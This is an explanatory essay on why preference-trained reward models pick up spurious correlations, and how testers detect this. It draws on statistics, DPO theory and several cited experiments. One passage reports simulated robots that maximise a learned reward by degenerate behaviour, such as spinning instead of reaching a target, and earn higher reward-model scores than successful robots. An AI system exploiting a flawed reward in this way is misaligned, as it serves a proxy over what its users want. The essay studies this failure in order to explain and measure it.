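The list of candidate features has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data, and models that build their own features break this condition. In *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) simulated 60 observations of 800 unrelated variables, then of 6,400, a thousand times each. The strongest correlation between the first variable and any other is about 0.42 with 800 variables and 0.48 with 6,400, according to the calculation used for the table. But when the researchers allowed combinations of four variables, the best combination from the 6,400 was practically indistinguishable from the first variable.

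There are about 70 trillion ways to choose four variables from 6,400, and the model can also tune the four weights. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) analyses the general case of combining s features chosen from p. Its approximation requires a sample larger than some multiple of s × ln(p/s), so the data needed grow almost in proportion to the number of features combined.

A neural network is a much more extreme case. If each of the 22.5 million parameters that Verhoeven and colleagues adjusted takes 16 bits, and every possible setting counts as a separate candidate, ln d is about 250 million. For PRISM's 57,900 pairs, the simple formula then gives a strongest chance correlation of 93. No correlation can exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing here. (Training doesn't try every setting, so this is a worst case.)

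Once training has stopped, the model is a single fixed candidate, so n independent held-out pairs measure its accuracy with an error of order 1/√n, however many parameters it has. This estimate becomes less reliable if a team tries 100 models on the same held-out pairs and keeps the best, because the pairs are then used to choose among 100 candidates.

The source of the data also has to stay the same. Thousands of bookings from a traveller's student years would remove the chance correlations in those years, but they wouldn't show what the traveller wants after getting a well-paid job.

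Finally, the feature must be unrelated to preference in the source. Fan and colleagues separated chance correlations from persistent ones in data on 12,718 genes from 148 prostate cancer samples. They shuffled the samples to destroy any real relationship, so the correlations that remained were due to chance alone. Strong correlations between genes and the part of the outcome their model had left unexplained were more common in the unshuffled data than in the shuffled data.

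### The claim that big databases must contain spurious correlations

Calude and Longo (2016) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*. They argue that very large databases must contain arbitrary correlations, and that the number of meaningless correlations increases with the amount of data. They were arguing against the idea that, with enough data, correlations can replace scientific theories.

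The argument uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a structure must be before some pattern becomes unavoidable. One example in the argument is the binary string 01100110, which has no three equally spaced digits that are all the same. Adding a 0 creates three equally spaced zeros (positions 1, 5 and 9), and adding a 1 creates three equally spaced ones (positions 3, 6 and 9). All 512 binary strings of nine digits contain such a triple. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to any number of symbols and any length of pattern, if the string is long enough.

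As another example, at any party of six, either three guests all know each other or three are all strangers to each other. Any one guest either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. If the guest knows three, then either two of those three know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with the guest, or none of them do and the three are mutual strangers. The same argument works if the guest is a stranger to three. Ramsey's theorem generalises this to larger groups and more kinds of relation.

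These theorems hold for every database above a certain size, including one filled by flipping coins, so the patterns they guarantee are not evidence of a law. Calude and Longo define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database.

The theorems don't contradict the 1/√n result, because they concern patterns that someone finds by searching. For example, an ordered record of 57,900 coin flips contains about 64 million sets of 27 equally spaced flips. Each set has a 1 in 67 million chance of being all heads or all tails, so on average the record contains about one such set. The next flip in that series is still 50–50, though someone who finds the set might take it for a law. The set also covers less than 0.05% of the record, so it gives no information about the rest.

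Doubling the length of the record roughly quadruples the number of equally spaced sets to search, so meaningless patterns can multiply as data accumulate. The 1/√n result concerns a fixed candidate, such as "every 2,000th flip is heads". As the number of flips grows, the share of heads among every 2,000th flip settles towards 50%. Calude and Longo note that nobody knows in advance which pattern will turn up, so no one could have put it on a fixed list.

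Larger samples shrink chance correlations even if the number of features also grows at an ordinary rate. With 50,000 observations, it would take more than 10^108 features to typically produce a chance correlation of 0.1.

The further claim that most correlations are spurious is weaker. It relies on a proof that almost all long strings are random, meaning that no program can shorten them much. The proof counts every possible string equally, but booking records aren't equally likely to be any string, because people usually choose hotels for reasons. The proof therefore can't establish what fraction of the correlations in a real preference dataset are spurious.

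The theorems are still useful as a baseline. *Ramsey Theory and Big Data* (Pawliuk, 2018), a set of slides that follows up their paper, considers a network of 100 points in which every pair is joined by a red or blue line and 30% of the triangles are a single colour. Goodman proved in 1959 that at least 24% of the triangles must be a single colour, however the lines are coloured, and random colouring gives 25% on average. The excess over about a quarter is therefore the interesting quantity. Pawliuk applies this comparison to the voting records of the 435 members of the US House of Representatives in 1984. A team that finds a pattern by searching preference data could likewise check how often the same search would find one in shuffled choices.

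### Many answers from the same people

The 1/√n result requires independent observations, and answers from one person often aren't independent. If half of all readers pick the longer answer 66% of the time and the other half pick it 34% of the time, length doesn't correlate with choice across the population. But it will in a sample that happens to include more readers from the first half, and asking the same readers more questions won't remove the correlation.

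In this example, any two scores from the same reader, each +1 or −1, have a correlation of 0.1. If a reader's m scores were independent, their sum would have variance m. With a correlation of ρ between scores, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different scores adds ρ, so the variance becomes m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing the total number of scores by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would be equally informative.

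With 41 pairs per person and a within-person correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 40 × 0.1, or 5. PRISM's 57,900 pairs therefore carry about as much information as 11,500 independent pairs. This raises the strongest correlation expected by chance among 1,000 features from about 0.014, if all the pairs were independent, to about 0.032.

Each additional judgement from the same person helps less than the one before. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula for effective sample size to find how many correlated judgements match a given number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, it takes 36 judgements from one person to match 8 independent ones, and 81 to match 9. No number of judgements can match 10, because the effective sample size always stays below 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

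Two datasets with similar numbers of pairs can therefore differ greatly in effective size. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) used 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset in one experiment, with a median of 225 pairs each. If everyone had supplied exactly 225, the total would be 45,000 pairs, fairly close to PRISM's. At the same within-person correlation, those pairs would be equivalent to only about 1,900 independent ones for learning about a population, a sixth of PRISM's effective size.

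The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), nobody has directly measured how strongly judgements correlate among groups of people who label data for chatbots. The within-person correlation also depends on the feature. If no traveller has a preference for even street numbers, 41 bookings from one traveller count as 41 independent tests of that feature. The loss of independent tests is largest for features on which individuals have firm but opposite tastes, which are the features a personalised model most needs to get right.

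Repeated judgements by one judge can be strongly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same items ten times. On one benchmark, across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The judges were not people, but the result is relevant to developers who use language models in place of human raters.

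Answers from different people can be correlated too, for instance if they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If answers within each group had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters would provide about as much precision as 48 independent raters. The paper distinguishes this loss of precision from a systematic shift in everyone's answers, which remains even if the raters are independent.

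### Who chooses to answer

A systematic shift can also arise because some people are more likely to answer than others. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of an average based on n responses from a population of N people:

error = data defect correlation × √((N − n)/n) × standard deviation of the answers

The data defect correlation is the correlation, across a population, between whether people respond and how they answer. Random sampling keeps it tiny, at around 1/√N, where N is the population size. When people choose whether to respond, it can be larger.

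Meng estimated the correlation between whether people supported a candidate and whether they reported their preference in the 2016 US presidential election by comparing a large survey with the actual results in each state. The correlation averaged about zero for Hillary Clinton's supporters and about −0.005 for Donald Trump's, which means that Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference. Meng calculated that with the same correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support only as accurately as a simple random sample of about 400 people.

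A correlation of −0.005 between supporting Trump and responding to a poll can noticeably bias the result. Suppose exactly half the population supports Trump, and 0.95% of his supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. His share of the responses will be 47.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points too low. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million responses is about 0.06 points, so a pollster who relied on it would be extremely confident in a wrong answer. If both response rates doubled, the error would still be 2.5 points, but the calculated margin would shrink.

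The same arithmetic applies to preference data. Suppose a chatbot has 230 million users, half of whom prefer long answers and half short ones. The chatbot asks each user once to compare a long answer with a short one. If 1.05% of those who prefer long answers respond and 0.95% of the others do, long answers will win 52.5% of about 2.3 million comparisons. On the scale of +1 and −1, that is a correlation of 0.05, more than 20 times the strongest chance correlation expected among 1,000 irrelevant features. By a significance test, this would be overwhelming evidence that users prefer long answers.

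A larger dataset can make up for biased selection, but only if it covers a very large share of the population. Meng compares a record covering 80% of a population with a 1% random survey to which 60% of people respond. The larger dataset is more accurate unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. But a dataset covering half of the US electorate, about 115 million people, has an effective sample size of no more than 400 if its data defect correlation is 0.05. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post about the result, notes that a 99% sample, by contrast, has almost no error even if the selection is somewhat biased.

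Analysts often try to correct for selection by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. Meng shows that this can reduce the error but rarely removes it, because the right weights depend on each person's probability of responding, which nobody knows exactly. Analysts also can't estimate the data defect correlation from the responses alone, since everyone in the dataset responded. Meng could estimate it only because the election results later showed how all voters had voted, and developers of preference models seldom have comparable data for their whole population.

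## Which spurious correlations remain in unlimited data

Selection bias can survive in a dataset of any size because it depends on who responds. Moya and colleagues study a problem that could remain even if everybody responded. They prove that standard preference training "generically" puts weight on spurious features, even with unlimited data, but the theorem has an exception that covers the standard textbook model of choice.

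### The best weights in unlimited data

The theorem is about Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. With linear scores, DPO is the same logistic regression as before, so the hotel example still applies.

Suppose the records contain one causal feature, quality of service, and one spurious feature, lobby size. For each pair, subtract the loser's features from the winner's. The analysis needs only these averages over all pairs:

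- μc and μs, the average differences in service and in lobby size
- C and S, the average squared differences in service and in lobby size
- K, the average product of the two differences, which is positive if hotels with better service tend to have larger lobbies

The size of each update depends on the probability the model gave the loser, as in the first hotel example. If the model scores the winner z points above the loser, that probability is close to ½ − z/4 when z is small. Moya and colleagues use this approximation. Its error is less than 0.02 for score differences up to 1 and less than 0.12 for differences up to 2, so it works best for people whose choices are fairly hard to predict.

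The weights on service (θc) and lobby size (θs) stop moving, on average, when

C × θc + K × θs = 2μc

K × θc + S × θs = 2μs

Solving these for the spurious weight gives

θs = 2(C × μs − K × μc) / (C × S − K²)

Moya and colleagues split the general version of this formula into two terms. The mean-bias term, which contains μs, arises because winners have larger lobbies on average. The leakage term, which contains −K × μc, arises because lobby size is correlated with service. The table shows both terms for C = S = 1, K = 0.8 and μc = 0.2.

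| Winners' average advantage in lobby size (μs) | Mean-bias term | Leakage term | Weight on lobby size | Weight on service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.11 | −0.89 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.16 | 0.89 | −0.89 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 | 1.11 |

The most important row is the second, where the model gives lobby size no weight even though winners have larger lobbies and lobby size is strongly correlated with service. This happens when winners' lobbies are larger by exactly the amount that their better service predicts, which here is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The weight is positive in the first row, where the difference in lobby size is larger than 0.16, and negative in the third, where it is smaller.

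### An exception to the theorem

Under the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" non-zero if either μs or K is non-zero. A footnote defines "generically" as outside a set of cases with measure zero, so a case picked at random has zero probability of falling in that set. The proof assumes that the averages can take any values, but in real data they may be linked in a way that puts them in that set.

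The averages are linked in this way if the traveller's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model and the records include every causal feature. To see why, suppose the two hotels in each pair are listed in random order, and let D be the first hotel's features minus the second's, so that D and −D are equally likely. Let θ† be the traveller's true weights, with zero for lobby size. Then θ†·D is the first hotel's score minus the second's.

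1. The traveller picks the first hotel with probability p, the logistic function of θ†·D. The winner-minus-loser difference is D if the first hotel wins and −D if it loses.
2. For a given D, the average winner-minus-loser difference is therefore D × (2p − 1), which is close to D × (θ†·D)/2 when score differences are small.
3. Averaging over all pairs gives μ = Σθ†/2, where μ is the list of average differences and Σ is the table of average squares and products (C, K and S).
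4. The equations for the best weights say that Σθ = 2μ. Substituting for μ gives Σθ = Σθ†, so θ = θ† as long as lobby size and service are not perfectly correlated.

The model recovers the true weights, including the zero weight. With two features, μc is C × θ†c/2 and μs is K × θ†c/2, so the mean-bias and leakage terms cancel exactly, as in the second row of the table.

The result also holds without the approximation. If the first hotel wins with probability p, a model with the true weights also predicts p. The weights move by D × (1 − p) if the first hotel wins and by −D × p if it loses. The expected move is p(1 − p)D − (1 − p)pD, which is zero for every pair.

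If every label reflects how good the answer really is, the theorem doesn't imply that preference training will reward answers for looking good. Moya and colleagues correctly point out that their theory doesn't require labels from a Bradley–Terry model, but something still has to stop the two terms from cancelling.

### What stops the terms from cancelling

The paper's appendices describe several simulated datasets, most of which differ from the exceptional case. One linear experiment draws the winner-minus-loser differences directly from a distribution with its own mean, so nothing links μ to Σ. Another makes the labels depend on the supposedly spurious features, so those features are causal.

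A third linear experiment does match the exception, because its labels follow a Bradley–Terry model on the causal features alone. The spurious weights should therefore end up near zero. Instead they grew, then shrank, and finished larger than predicted. Moya and colleagues attribute this to score differences too large for their approximation.

Slow training could produce the same curve. If features have variance 1 and each causal feature has a correlation of 0.75 with its spurious partner, the approximate equations predict that, at the paper's step size, the spurious weight peaks after about 4,200 of the paper's 15,000 steps. The peak is 31% of the value where the causal weight eventually settles, and the spurious weight is still at 15% of that value when training stops. A developer who always stops after the same number of steps would therefore keep some spurious weight however large the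 dataset was.

The linear experiment on deployment error is harder to interpret. Its labels also depend only on causal features, but after the spurious features changed sign, accuracy levelled off just below 50% as the training set grew from 200 pairs to 50,000. The experiment limited the overall size of the weights, and a binding limit can by itself put weight on spurious features. A penalty on large weights has the same effect if it stays fixed relative to the average loss per pair. In the second row of the table, adding 0.025 times the sum of the squared weights to the average loss changes the weights from 0.40 and 0 to 0.28 and 0.08, because splitting the weight between two correlated features keeps the sum of squares low. The limit may explain the experiment's result, but that depends on the size of the true weights, which the appendix doesn't report.

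In another experiment, on reward models, the spurious feature never varies separately from one of the causal features, so the data determine only the sum of their two weights. The theorem excludes this case because its formula would divide by zero, but here too, more data of the same kind wouldn't separate the two weights.

If the data vary the features separately, a spurious feature keeps its weight in unlimited data only if either it carries information about the person's choice that the measured causal features lack, or the model is misspecified, meaning that no weights that training can reach give the right probabilities. Suppose a traveller will walk up to 1 km and no further, and hotels beyond 1 km tend to run shuttle buses. A model linear in distance can't represent the cut-off, so it will penalise shuttle buses even if the traveller doesn't care about them.

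### A noisy measurement of the real cause

Missing information is probably the more common reason, because few records measure exactly what a person cares about. Suppose the traveller cares about actual service and the records contain an inspector's rating of it. Across pairs of hotels, the difference in actual service has variance 1. The difference in ratings equals the difference in actual service plus an independent error with variance 1. The difference in lobby size, in suitable units, also equals the difference in actual service plus an independent error, but with variance 0.5.

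The variance of the rating difference is then 2, the variance of the lobby difference is 1.5, and their covariance is 1. Each has a covariance of 1 with actual service. The best linear predictor of actual service gives the rating a weight a and lobby size a weight b that satisfy

2a + b = 1

a + 1.5b = 1

so a = 0.25 and b = 0.5. Lobby size gets twice the weight of the rating, even though a bigger lobby has no effect on what the traveller wants. If the traveller's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model on actual service, a preference model fitted to unlimited pairs learns these same weights, multiplied by the traveller's true weight on service (in the small-difference approximation).

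The table shows how often the model would pick the hotel with better service, assuming normally distributed differences.

| Model | Lobby size tracks service, as in training | Lobby size unrelated to service | Relationship reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and lobby size | 83% | 62% | 33% |
| Rating alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Held-out data from the city where the bookings were made would favour the first model by eight percentage points.

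More accurate measurement helps. If ten inspectors with independent errors rated each hotel, the error variance of the average would fall to 0.1, and the weights would become 0.77 for the rating and 0.15 for lobby size. The weight on lobby size would be zero if lobby size were only a noisy copy of the rating, because it would add no information beyond the rating.

### The part of deployment error that more data cannot reduce

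To separate the errors that data can fix from those it can't, Moya and colleagues compare three sets of weights: those fitted to n training pairs, those that unlimited training pairs would produce, and those that would work best in deployment, where people use the model. The error in deployment, relative to the best weights there, is then a sum:

deployment error = shift term + estimation term

The shift term is the loss in deployment from using the unlimited-data weights instead of the best weights. The estimation term is the additional loss from having only n pairs.

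The upper bound on the estimation term depends on the distance between the fitted weights and the unlimited-data weights, measured so that errors that barely affect predictions count for little. With ten features, the paper's 95% bound on this distance falls from 0.72 at 200 pairs to 0.05 at 50,000. A penalty on the weights adds a small constant to this bound. The shift term does not depend on the number of pairs.

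In the service example with lobby size reversed, the unlimited-data model gives the rating a weight of 0.25 and lobby size a weight of 0.5, while the best weights in deployment are 0.25 and −0.5. The unlimited-data model is 50 percentage points less accurate in deployment than the best deployment model, which would be right 83% of the time. This comparison is demanding because the best deployment model exploits the reversed correlation. A model that used only the rating would also be less accurate than the best deployment model, by eight points.

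This division holds for any model and any pair of data sources, so it doesn't prove that the shift term is positive. In the exceptional case, the shift term is zero for any new city where the traveller's tastes are the same, because the unlimited-data weights are the traveller's true weights, which are also the best weights there.

If the causal features behave as before, moving to a new city changes the average log-probability the model assigns to people's choices by, to a first approximation, half the spurious weight times the change in μs. If winners in the new city have the same average advantage in lobby size, the average log-probability stays about the same. If the advantage vanishes, lobby size becomes noise in the score and still causes some wrong predictions, as in the middle column of the table.

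### Results with neural networks and hotel descriptions

The theory assumes that training only changes the weights on a fixed list of features. Neural networks can also change which features they compute, so Moya and colleagues tested whether the same failure appears in them. In their simulation, a hidden quality score determines which option is better. Ten "causal" inputs are noisy measurements of quality. Ten "spurious" inputs and one extra shortcut input are also correlated with quality. A fixed random network mixes all 21 inputs before they reach the model.

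This is a much stronger form of the noisy-measurement example. Judging by the listed settings, the shortcut appears to be six times the quality score plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, while each causal reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Before the scrambling, if the errors are independent, the shortcut alone carries about 160 times as much information about quality as the ten causal readings together. None of the inputs causes the simulated preferences, which depend on quality itself. The inputs differ only in that the causal readings keep their relationship with quality in deployment, while the others may not.

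To measure reliance on the unstable inputs, the researchers used the spurious gap:

spurious gap = accuracy when spurious features favour the better option − accuracy when they favour the worse one

After ordinary training the gap was about 0.7, whereas a model that ignored the spurious features would have a gap of about zero. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlation, the model picked the better option about 25% of the time. Its accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. Adding pairs of nearly equal options with random labels to the training data did raise accuracy.

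The hotel experiment trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for one pass over 5,000 pairs of written hotel descriptions. Besides building age, lobby size and number of employees, the spurious details included the street number, the floor, the year of renovation and the tier of the hotel chain. In the training data, these details tracked the hotel's true value to the traveller with a correlation strength of 0.99. Each test condition had 2,000 pairs.

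| Relationship between spurious details and true value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92% |
| Removed | 74% |
| Reversed | 64% |

(The middle figure is slightly odd. The paper gives accuracies of 74.5% and 77.8% for the two answer options separately, and the overall figure of 74.0% is below both.)

The traveller in this simulation always prefers the hotel with the higher true value, and the descriptions contain the details that determine it. The causal features are therefore sufficient in principle, but the model would have to learn how to combine price, distance, star rating and amenities, whose value depends on the traveller's needs. A single spurious detail predicts the preference nearly as well and is much easier to learn. The model evidently learned something about the causal features, since its accuracy stayed above 50% when the correlation was reversed. With only 5,000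 training pairs, though, the experiment can't show what would happen with unlimited data. The neural-network simulation is better evidence on that question, but its causal inputs are so weak that reliance on the shortcut is unsurprising.

### Robots that scored well on held-out preferences

Earlier experiments found high held-out accuracy alongside very poor behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They produced good and bad attempts by adding varying amounts of noise to a skilled robot's actions, then used each task's known true reward to label the better attempt in each pair.

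They fitted each reward model to 52,326 preference pairs and gave it all the information needed to work out the true reward. They then trained a new robot by trial and error to maximize the learned reward, and another to maximize the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy of the reward model | Success rate when trained on the learned reward | Success rate when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
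| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward model gave a higher score to the robot trained on it than to the more successful robot, so the low success rates weren't due to a failure of the trial-and-error training. In the reaching task, for example, the robot trained on the reward model folded its arm and spun very fast. The reward model gave this an average score of 45.0, against 3.4 for the robot that usually reached the target.

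The feeding task shows how such an error arises. In nearly all the training attempts, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front, so moving it further along that line nearly always brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, but the true reward depended on the absolute distance. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference keeps decreasing while the distance grows, so the model gave its highest scores to moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

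Here the model used a causal feature in the wrong way. It had seen very few examples of positions behind the head, and more attempts from the same source would add them only slowly. Trial-and-error training made the problem worse because it searches for whatever scores highest, including positions rare or absent in the training data. In the hotel experiments, by contrast, the researchers imposed the distribution shift themselves.

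Tien and colleagues also removed irrelevant inputs from the reaching task, such as the angles and speeds of the robot's joints. Performance improved drastically, and it got worse almost linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs left in. Removing them also slightly raised held-out accuracy, so the training data contained some evidence that these inputs were irrelevant, and more data might have reduced part of the error. The experiments show that tens of thousands of pairs and high held-out accuracy aren't enough to prevent spurious correlations, but they don't show which would remain with unlimited pairs.

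### Correlations built in when the pairs are made

The way developers produce preference pairs can also create a persistent correlation. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi et al., 2026) examined a cheap method that needs no human raters. A large and a small language model answer every question, and the developer records the large model's answer as preferred.

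Any difference in style between the two models then predicts the label. Suppose the large model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the small one in 30%. A classifier that looks only for bullet points, and guesses when both answers or neither have them, will identify the "preferred" answer 70% of the time. In general its accuracy is

½ + ½ × |difference between the two models' rates|

and the size of the dataset doesn't appear in this formula. An overall difference of zero isn't reassuring either. The large model might use more bullet points in answers to maths questions and fewer in ordinary conversation. The two differences could cancel on average, but a reward model can tell the topics apart and use a different shortcut in each.

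Drawing answers from many models weakens the correlation between bullet points and preference, because the model that uses more bullet points won't always write the preferred answer. It doesn't remove a correlation that holds across models in general, for example if stronger models tend to write longer answers.

Curci and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on both kinds of data. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 percentage points with answers from many models, ranked by a language model judge. It fell by 0.1 points with answers from a single pair of models, averaged over several pairs. The labels were also chosen differently, so style may not account for the whole difference. Adding answers from more models without a judge made up part of the difference for most of the models tested.

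### When the labels reward appearance

The discussion so far assumes that the recorded choices follow what the person really wants, but a rater in a hurry may choose whichever answer looks better. Appearance then directly affects the labels and predicts them best, so the model should give it nearly all the weight, even if it also has a perfect measure of true quality. The exception doesn't help here, because the true weights behind the labels are weights on appearance.

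If appearance and quality have a correlation of 0.8 and follow a joint normal distribution, a model that ranks answers perfectly by appearance will pick the better of two answers about 80% of the time. If the rater checks each answer carefully, and the judgements have a correlation of 0.95 with quality, the figure rises to about 90%. Collecting more of the hurried judgements based on appearance would leave it at 80%.

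An answer's appearance is a causal feature if the model is meant to predict one person's clicks, but a spurious one if it is meant to predict what the person would choose after reading both answers properly. The person's quick choices are a biased record of that considered preference.

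## Tests that reveal reliance on spurious features

Researchers who simulate preferences choose which features are spurious, so they can directly measure how much a model relies on them, as Moya and colleagues did with the spurious gap. Nobody has a list of the spurious features for a model trained on real people's choices. A tester can measure how a suspected feature, such as answer length, affects the score, or search for features that might be spurious.

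### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one option that differ in a single property. The tester gives both to a trained reward model and subtracts one score from the other. (Counterfactual memorisation compares different models on the same pair. Here the model stays the same and the answer changes.)

Suppose a guest asks a hotel chatbot when check-out is, and the tester suspects that the reward model favours long answers. The scores are invented.

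| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "Check-out is at 11 a.m." | 2.0 |
| "Check-out at this hotel is at 11 o'clock in the morning." | 2.1 |
| "Check-out is at 11 a.m., and you can leave your bags at reception until six." | 2.9 |

The "o'clock" answer adds words but no information, so its advantage of about 0.1 points over the short answer comes from length. That gives it a 52% chance of beating the short answer. The answer about bags is a careless rewrite because it also adds information. It scores 0.9 points more than the short answer, which gives it a 71% chance, but most of those points come from the extra information. A tester who attributed them all to length would greatly overestimate the model's length bias.

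Comparing the average scores of long and short answers in an existing dataset has the same problem, because the long answers may also be more complete. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had a language model, GPT-4o, write the counterfactual versions. GPT-4o also changed things it was supposed to leave alone, and it nearly always corrected typos. The researchers' remedy was to rewrite every text twice and compare the two rewrites with each other:

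effect of a property = average of (score of the rewrite with the property − score of the rewrite without it)

One experiment compared two ways of estimating how much a film review's score depends on whether the review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. The researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Across the whole experiment, the estimate from comparing originals with rewrites moved further from zero as the researchers added typos, while the estimate from comparing pairs of rewrites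 stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the tested property. Typo correction plausibly meets the first condition, but changing the length of the answer about bags does not, because lengthening an answer tends to add information and shortening it tends to remove it. The two rewrites would then differ in content as well as length, and the estimate would still be 0.9.

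When Reber and colleagues applied the double-rewrite method to several leading reward models, they found much smaller effects for length than the comparison of averages gave. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of that comparison. Padding might also explain the small effects, because it can make a lengthened answer repetitive and lower its score. Information added during lengthening doesn't explain them, because it would probably have inflated the estimates.

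Counterfactual pairs are cheap (rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60), but they test only the properties that someone thought of and that a rewriter can change. The average effect across pairs can also hide opposite effects. For example, a reward model might give higher scores to long answers on legal questions and to short answers on questions about check-out times.

### Finding suspects with sparse autoencoders

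In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search preference data for features that might be spurious. They start with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. For each preference pair, they subtract one response's embedding from the other's.

The individual numbers in an embedding rarely mean anything to a reader, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a few features out of a larger set. A common way to keep the number of active features small, described in *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), is to add a penalty on their absolute sizes to the rebuilding error. Each feature gets a description based on the texts where it is most active, such as "uses headers and several paragraphs". A logistic regression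 then estimates how strongly each feature predicts which response people preferred.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* traces most of the preference signal across seven datasets to a small number of such features. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that only five to ten features account for much of the signal in six datasets.

The method also distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If the two responses in every pair are about equally long, the data can't show whether raters prefer longer answers. PRISM's limit of 50 words per answer must have made this preference somewhat harder to measure.

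A sparse autoencoder can't find a property that the embedding doesn't encode, which might include whether a calculation is correct. The feature descriptions can also be loose. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), a sentence about how a well-crafted story engages its readers activates a feature described as guidance and support. That paper puts the autoencoder inside the reward model, where each feature has a weight in the final score. The weights describe that model, whereas Movva and colleagues' regression describes a dataset.

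### Finding suspects with short programs

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses GPT-4o to find candidate spurious features. GPT-4o reads 40 examples at a time, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that recur in them, such as "the response has more than 300 words". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Another language model checks the code against the pattern's description, and the pipeline merges near-duplicates.

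The pipeline then runs every surviving pattern on every example and tests whether the pattern is associated with a label. It corrects for the number of tests so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the reported associations should be false. It keeps a pattern only if the association appears again in the held-out 30% of examples.

Ravuru and Srivastava measure each association with an odds ratio. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, it is

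odds ratio = (preferred ÷ rejected, among responses with the pattern) / (preferred ÷ rejected, among the others)

In the Safety part of the benchmark, 89% of responses with apologetic language were the preferred ones, compared with roughly 24% of the other responses. I calculated the second figure from the odds ratio, which was 25.5.

The highest odds ratio was 161. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute it to apologetic refusals, but their detailed results show a narrower pattern, in which the prompt involves personal information and the response contains a refusal phrase. To two decimal places, all the matching responses were preferred ones. If no rejected response matched, the odds ratio would be infinite, and any finite value would depend on how the calculation handles the zero. A common correction adds 0.5 to each of the four counts. With invented counts of 22 matches among 135 preferred responses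 and none among 405 rejected ones, the corrected odds ratio is 161. A single match among the rejected responses would lower it to 53.

The table shows one pattern from each of four other parts of the benchmark. The last percentage in each row is approximate, worked out from the odds ratio and the percentage before it.

| Part | Pattern | Associated outcome | Share with this outcome, pattern present | Share with this outcome, pattern absent | Odds ratio |
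|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 42% | 6.4 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 86% | 21% | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Preferred | 47% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 84% | 72% | 2.0 |

Responses with a given feature can lose most of their comparisons even when the feature's odds ratio is above 1. In the Factuality row, responses with headers were more likely to be preferred than responses without them, but most responses with headers still lost.

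In the sixth part, Precise_IF, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this part may contain no surface patterns, or may contain some that short programs can't express. Patterns in tone or topic, for example, are hard to capture in a line of code.

A pattern that passes isn't necessarily spurious either. In Ties, responses that named a Harry Potter house were more often preferred. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to annotation noise, but the house names would be correct answers if a prompt asked for the name of a house. Similarly, those Safety responses were probably better because they refused to hand over someone's personal information, even if the apology was incidental.

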